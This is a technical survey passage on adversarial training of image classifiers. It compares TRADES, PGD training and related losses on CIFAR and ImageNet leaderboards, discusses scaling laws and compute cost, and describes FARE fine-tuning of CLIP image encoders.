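Changing the loss can still have a measurable effect with this much data. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) compares TRADES with a version that weights training images by how vulnerable they are to attack. Both networks were WideResNet-28-10s, trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512 with 20 million images from the newer diffusion model. Reweighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.03% to 64.31% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.33% to 89.73%.

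The gain is several times the variation between runs. However, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TRADES with the same network, number of images, batch size and number of epochs, and got 91.17% clean accuracy and 64.27% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reweighted loss therefore only matched the robustness of a better-tuned TRADES baseline, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

### Scaling laws with one loss

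Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more compute could take this approach. They adopted the training settings of Wang and colleagues, including TRADES with β = 5, and trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets held 5 to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities. To the results they fitted formulas such as

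$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ describe how fast the loss falls as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images.

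According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By this rule, the best network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, on more images. It reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result is 0.9 points higher than the larger network's, though slightly better generated images may have helped.

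Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, processed 500 million training images, counting repeats, and reached 93.68% natural and 73.71% robust accuracy. They estimate that training, including the attacks, takes about $7822ND$ arithmetic operations. By this estimate, the best network of Wang and colleagues took roughly $2\times10^{20}$ operations and this one took $1.4\times10^{21}$. Using seven times the compute, and allocating it better, raised robust accuracy by three points with the same loss and the same β.

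The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy even with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, several hundred million times what their best network used. Since every run used the same loss, the fit can't show whether another loss would approach the limit faster or level off at a different accuracy.

Part of that limit may come from the attack. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those attacked images. From their answers, the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, or showed something else. If people can classify all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90.5%, close to the fitted limit. The estimate is rough because only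 three people rated the images, all from the research team.

This finding casts doubt on Pang and colleagues' assumption that a permitted perturbation never changes the correct label. If an attack changes an image of a horse so that people see a deer, PGD training and TRADES both train the network to give an answer that most people would call wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks used during training also create such images.

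### The CIFAR leaderboards in 2026

RobustBench records each network's architecture and whether it was trained on extra data, but not its training loss. The next table adds the loss for selected CIFAR-10 entries as they stood in April 2026. Accuracies are in percent, and the robust accuracy is the lowest that any accepted attack has produced.

| Rank | Entry | Network | Added images | Loss | Clean | Robust |
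|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | TRADES, β = 5 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 9 | Cui and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | Modified KL | 92.16 | 67.73 |
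| 10 | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | TRADES, β = 5 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| 20 | Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | Squared error, β = 3 | 89.01 | 63.35 |
| 36 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | TRADES | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 65 | Rice and colleagues | WideResNet-34-20 | none | PGD training | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| 67 | Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
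| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | PGD training | 87.14 | 44.04 |

A leaderboard is observational evidence. Its entries differ in network, data, training time and many smaller settings, and nobody assigned the losses at random. The entries in 1st and 67th place both use TRADES with almost the same β, but their robust accuracies differ by 20.6 points. Differences other than the loss are therefore large enough to produce most of the ranking.

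The leading entries also aren't independent evidence for TRADES. Wang and colleagues started from the code of Rebuffi and colleagues, and Bartoldson and colleagues started from the settings of Wang and colleagues. Each team changed the part it was studying and kept the loss. When Gowal and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with extra images, TRADES was only about one point more robust than PGD training. So if Rebuffi and colleagues had used PGD training, the top entries might now be PGD-trained networks with only slightly lower scores.

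The entries ranked 9 and 10 offer the closest comparison of losses, since they use the same architecture and number of generated images. The modified KL loss of Cui and colleagues, developed from their decoupled form of the divergence, is 0.42 points more robust and 0.28 points less accurate on clean images than the other entry. On CIFAR-100, it improves on both measures, with Croce and colleagues listing 73.85% clean and 39.18% robust accuracy, compared with 72.58% and 38.77% for TRADES on the same architecture. However, two pairs of single networks from different teams are weak evidence for a robustness gain of 0.4 points.

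The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, shows why the last column matters. It takes the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, the highest figure in Bunzel's *VanillaBench*. An attack that replaces this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's 73.71%, so the apparent gain came from AutoAttack being the weaker attack on MeanSparse.

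Some entries improve the trade-off without changing the training loss. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust WideResNet-70-16 and a second network, without training either of them further. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, which leads the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. MixedNUTS is therefore almost eight points more accurate on clean images and less than one point less robust, whereas lowering β from 5 to 2 in the CIFAR-10 sweep gained only 1.3 points of clean accuracy and lost one point of robustness. However, MixedNUTS has to run a second network on every image.

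### ImageNet

ImageNet entries are tested against perturbations of up to 4/255, half the CIFAR limit. In the May 2026 version of the list that Croce and colleagues maintain, the two most robust networks were Swin-L models, large vision transformers that divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate. One, MIMIR, builds on masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. It had 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. The other, by Liu and colleagues, had 78.92% and 59.56%.

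Architecture and size account for large differences here. Singh and colleagues contributed four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, all with the same modification to the first layers:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 74.10 | 52.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 77.00 | 57.70 |

Going from the smallest to the largest added 8.2 points of robustness and 4.3 points of clean accuracy. No change of loss on CIFAR-10 improved both by that much under a sound test.

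Two older entries from Salman and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-50-2, have exactly the accuracies that *Generalist++* reports for PGD training, so its PGD baselines were probably these published networks rather than newly trained ones. If so, Generalist's small lead on ImageNet may come from a different training recipe as well as a different method.

### Computing cost per update

The losses also differ in how much compute an update takes. A backward pass through the network takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Half of it computes the gradients with respect to the image and the values inside the network, and the other half computes the gradients with respect to the weights. An ordinary update therefore takes about three forward passes' worth of compute per image. An attack step takes about two, because it needs a forward pass and only the first half of the backward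 pass.

With a ten-step attack, PGD training uses 20 units of compute for the attack and 3 for the update. Half-half mixing updates the weights on both the natural and the attacked image, which adds 3 more. TRADES also uses both images, but it computes the natural prediction before the attack starts, which adds another unit for a total of 27. The table shows these totals divided by the compute for an ordinary update.

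| Training | Ten attack steps | Three attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PGD training | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Half-half mixing, both versions of each image | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Half-half mixing, half of each batch attacked | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| TRADES | 9.0 | 4.3 |

The figure for TRADES with ten steps agrees with the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that adversarial training takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Replacing the KL divergence with squared error changes only a calculation on the output probabilities, so it adds almost no compute.

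With ten attack steps, TRADES takes about 17% more compute than PGD training. With three steps, which are often used on ImageNet to save compute, it takes about 44% more, because the attack is a smaller share of the total. TRADES also needs roughly twice the memory during the update if the network processes both versions of each image together. On a large network, a team could use those resources for a bigger model or longer training, so PGD training can be the sensible choice even if TRADES is slightly better per update.

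### Squared error for CLIP image encoders

Squared error has another use in models that output no class probabilities. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. Other systems, including chatbots that accept pictures, reuse its image encoder. FARE, a method from 2024, fine-tunes this encoder so that attacks can't move the embeddings far. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\phi$ the copy in training. The loss for an image $x$ is

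$$\max_{x'}\,\|\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The method works more like PGD training, with the original embedding in place of the label, although its formula resembles the squared-error penalty in TRADES. The target is fixed, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the attacked embedding, as it can in TRADES. The method also needs no separate natural loss. The unmodified image is one of the attacker's options, so a small loss also keeps $\phi(x)$ close to $\phi_0(x)$.

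The alternative is to fine-tune the encoder with cross-entropy on attacked images from a labelled dataset, using the embedding of each class name to represent the class. This trains the encoder directly for robust classification, but constrains the embeddings only as far as those classes require, so details that a chatbot needs to describe a picture may get lost. FARE limits all changes to the image embedding. The embedding's dot product with any caption embedding of length 1 can change by at most the distance in the loss, so a squared distance of 0.04 allows a change of at most 0.2. FARE needs no labels, but it also preserves the original encoder's mistakes, which cross-entropy training could correct.
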